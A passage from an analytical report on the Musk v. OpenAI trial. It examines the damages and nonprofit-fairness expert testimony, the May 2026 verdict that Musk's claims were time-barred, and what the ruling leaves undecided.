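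Wazzan, Musk's only damages expert, also hadn't calculated any gains for Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's employees. Musk was asking Brockman to hand over a stake worth nearly $30 billion, but Wazzan had no figure for how much of it was wrongful. Estimating the gain from lifting the caps would have required each holder's old cap and a forecast of OpenAI's profits, and Wazzan's method used neither.

### Whether the charity was treated fairly

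David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on how nonprofits are run, gave the testimony that most directly addressed value. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit gave up significant value to others without properly assessing what it got in return. He also questioned whether the deals were fair to the nonprofit.

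Schizer criticized how the board made its decisions, but he doesn't appear to have estimated any loss. His criticism is reasonable for the 2023 deal in particular, which let Microsoft collect up to $60 billion more before most of the profit went to the charity, with that limit due to rise by 20 percent a year. The board could hardly know what it was giving up without forecasting the size and timing of OpenAI's profits. But a board that does too little work can still get a good price by luck, so Schizer's testimony doesn't establish that the charity lost money.

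His criticism of the 2025 exchange was also weaker than it sounded in court. OpenAI's April brief quotes his earlier deposition, where he said his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. The quotation is short and OpenAI's lawyers chose it, so some context may be missing. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with a strong view that the charity was underpaid in October 2025.

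John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified for OpenAI that Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong, and disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. Local News Matters reports two of his reasons: some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, and in one case Coates couldn't understand how Schizer had reached his conclusion. Coates also argued that the nonprofit had benefited from creating the for-profit company, saying that growth from $60 million to $200 billion is very rare.

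Coates was right that an opinion about lost value needs numbers. But the growth he described doesn't refute Schizer's argument, because a rich charity can still have been underpaid. The trial reports don't mention Coates valuing that claim either. When one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked money for any part of its mission, Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more if its board had done its job.

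Daniel Hemel, a tax law expert who also testified for OpenAI, had looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it isn't exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and gave the example of the trust that runs a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

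The Hershey example is good evidence that OpenAI did nothing strange by setting up a for-profit arm in 2019, but it has little to do with the caps. A charity can own a large company and keep its right to the profits, and the example doesn't help decide what a charity should be paid for giving up that right.

In another comparison, Molo told the jury it was as if a museum's gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He also suggested to Altman that OpenAI could have raised donations instead of making deals with Microsoft, and mentioned that Stanford had raised over $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that he didn't believe he could have got much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit by any route.

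Altman had the stronger argument in this exchange. At $3 billion a year in donations, OpenAI would have needed about 40 years to collect the $122 billion it raised from investors in the March 2026 round (calculated). But OpenAI could also have raised money from investors and still kept more of the profit above the old caps for the charity.

The jurors heard little about the only outside review of the exchange, by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The judge let OpenAI's witnesses mention their talks with the two officials, but not what the officials had decided. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers couldn't have questioned anyone there about the decisions.

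### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The second phase had already begun, and its first witness, Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce that the jury had finished.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the two sides disputed whether his claim had arisen before August 2021. OpenAI argued that it had, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dates from 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps.

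That account of 2023 doesn't match the known contracts. The 2023 deal gave Microsoft a new cap of six times its investment, and OpenAI removed the caps only in October 2025. Musk would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the 20 percent yearly increase made the cap much weaker.

Musk's best evidence on timing was probably a text he sent Altman in 2022, after reading that Microsoft might invest more, saying that it felt like "a bait and switch". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) carries a CNN report that Altman agreed it "feels bad". But Altman also reminded Musk that he had turned down OpenAI's offer of equity in the capped company. The exchange therefore also helped OpenAI, since it suggested that Musk had known about the for-profit arm for some time.

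### What the verdict leaves undecided

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Both sides have described the result in ways that suit them. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision, while Molo called the time limit a technical defence. Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft, misleadingly announced that the jury had found OpenAI and its founders "not liable" for breaching a charitable trust.

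The court therefore made no finding on whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone breached it, or what the charity's old claim was worth. It also didn't endorse any part of Wazzan's estimate or choose between Schizer and Coates.

The verdict bears even less on the October 2025 exchange than on the earlier deals. The exchange closed more than a year after Musk sued, so a claim about that deal alone could hardly have been too late. But OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk never amended his complaint to challenge the exchange. In March, Molo told the judge he would mention that it had happened without going into much detail. Three weeks later, Musk called undoing it the "most fundamental" thing he wanted.

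A donor is badly placed to bring a case about the price, though someone else could in principle. The judge had already ruled that Musk couldn't recover money on the charity's behalf. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are poorly suited to enforcing the rules for nonprofits. The obvious alternatives are the two attorneys general, who had chosen not to object to the exchange.

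Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The May 2026 reports of the appeal cover only his announcement, not any later ruling.

Musk's chances on appeal looked poor at the time. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Musk's deadline to sue depended on what he knew and when. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Even if Musk won, the appeals court would most likely send the case back for another trial without deciding what the charity was owed. He would then need a new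 estimate, because Wazzan's can't show how much the charity lost when the caps ended.
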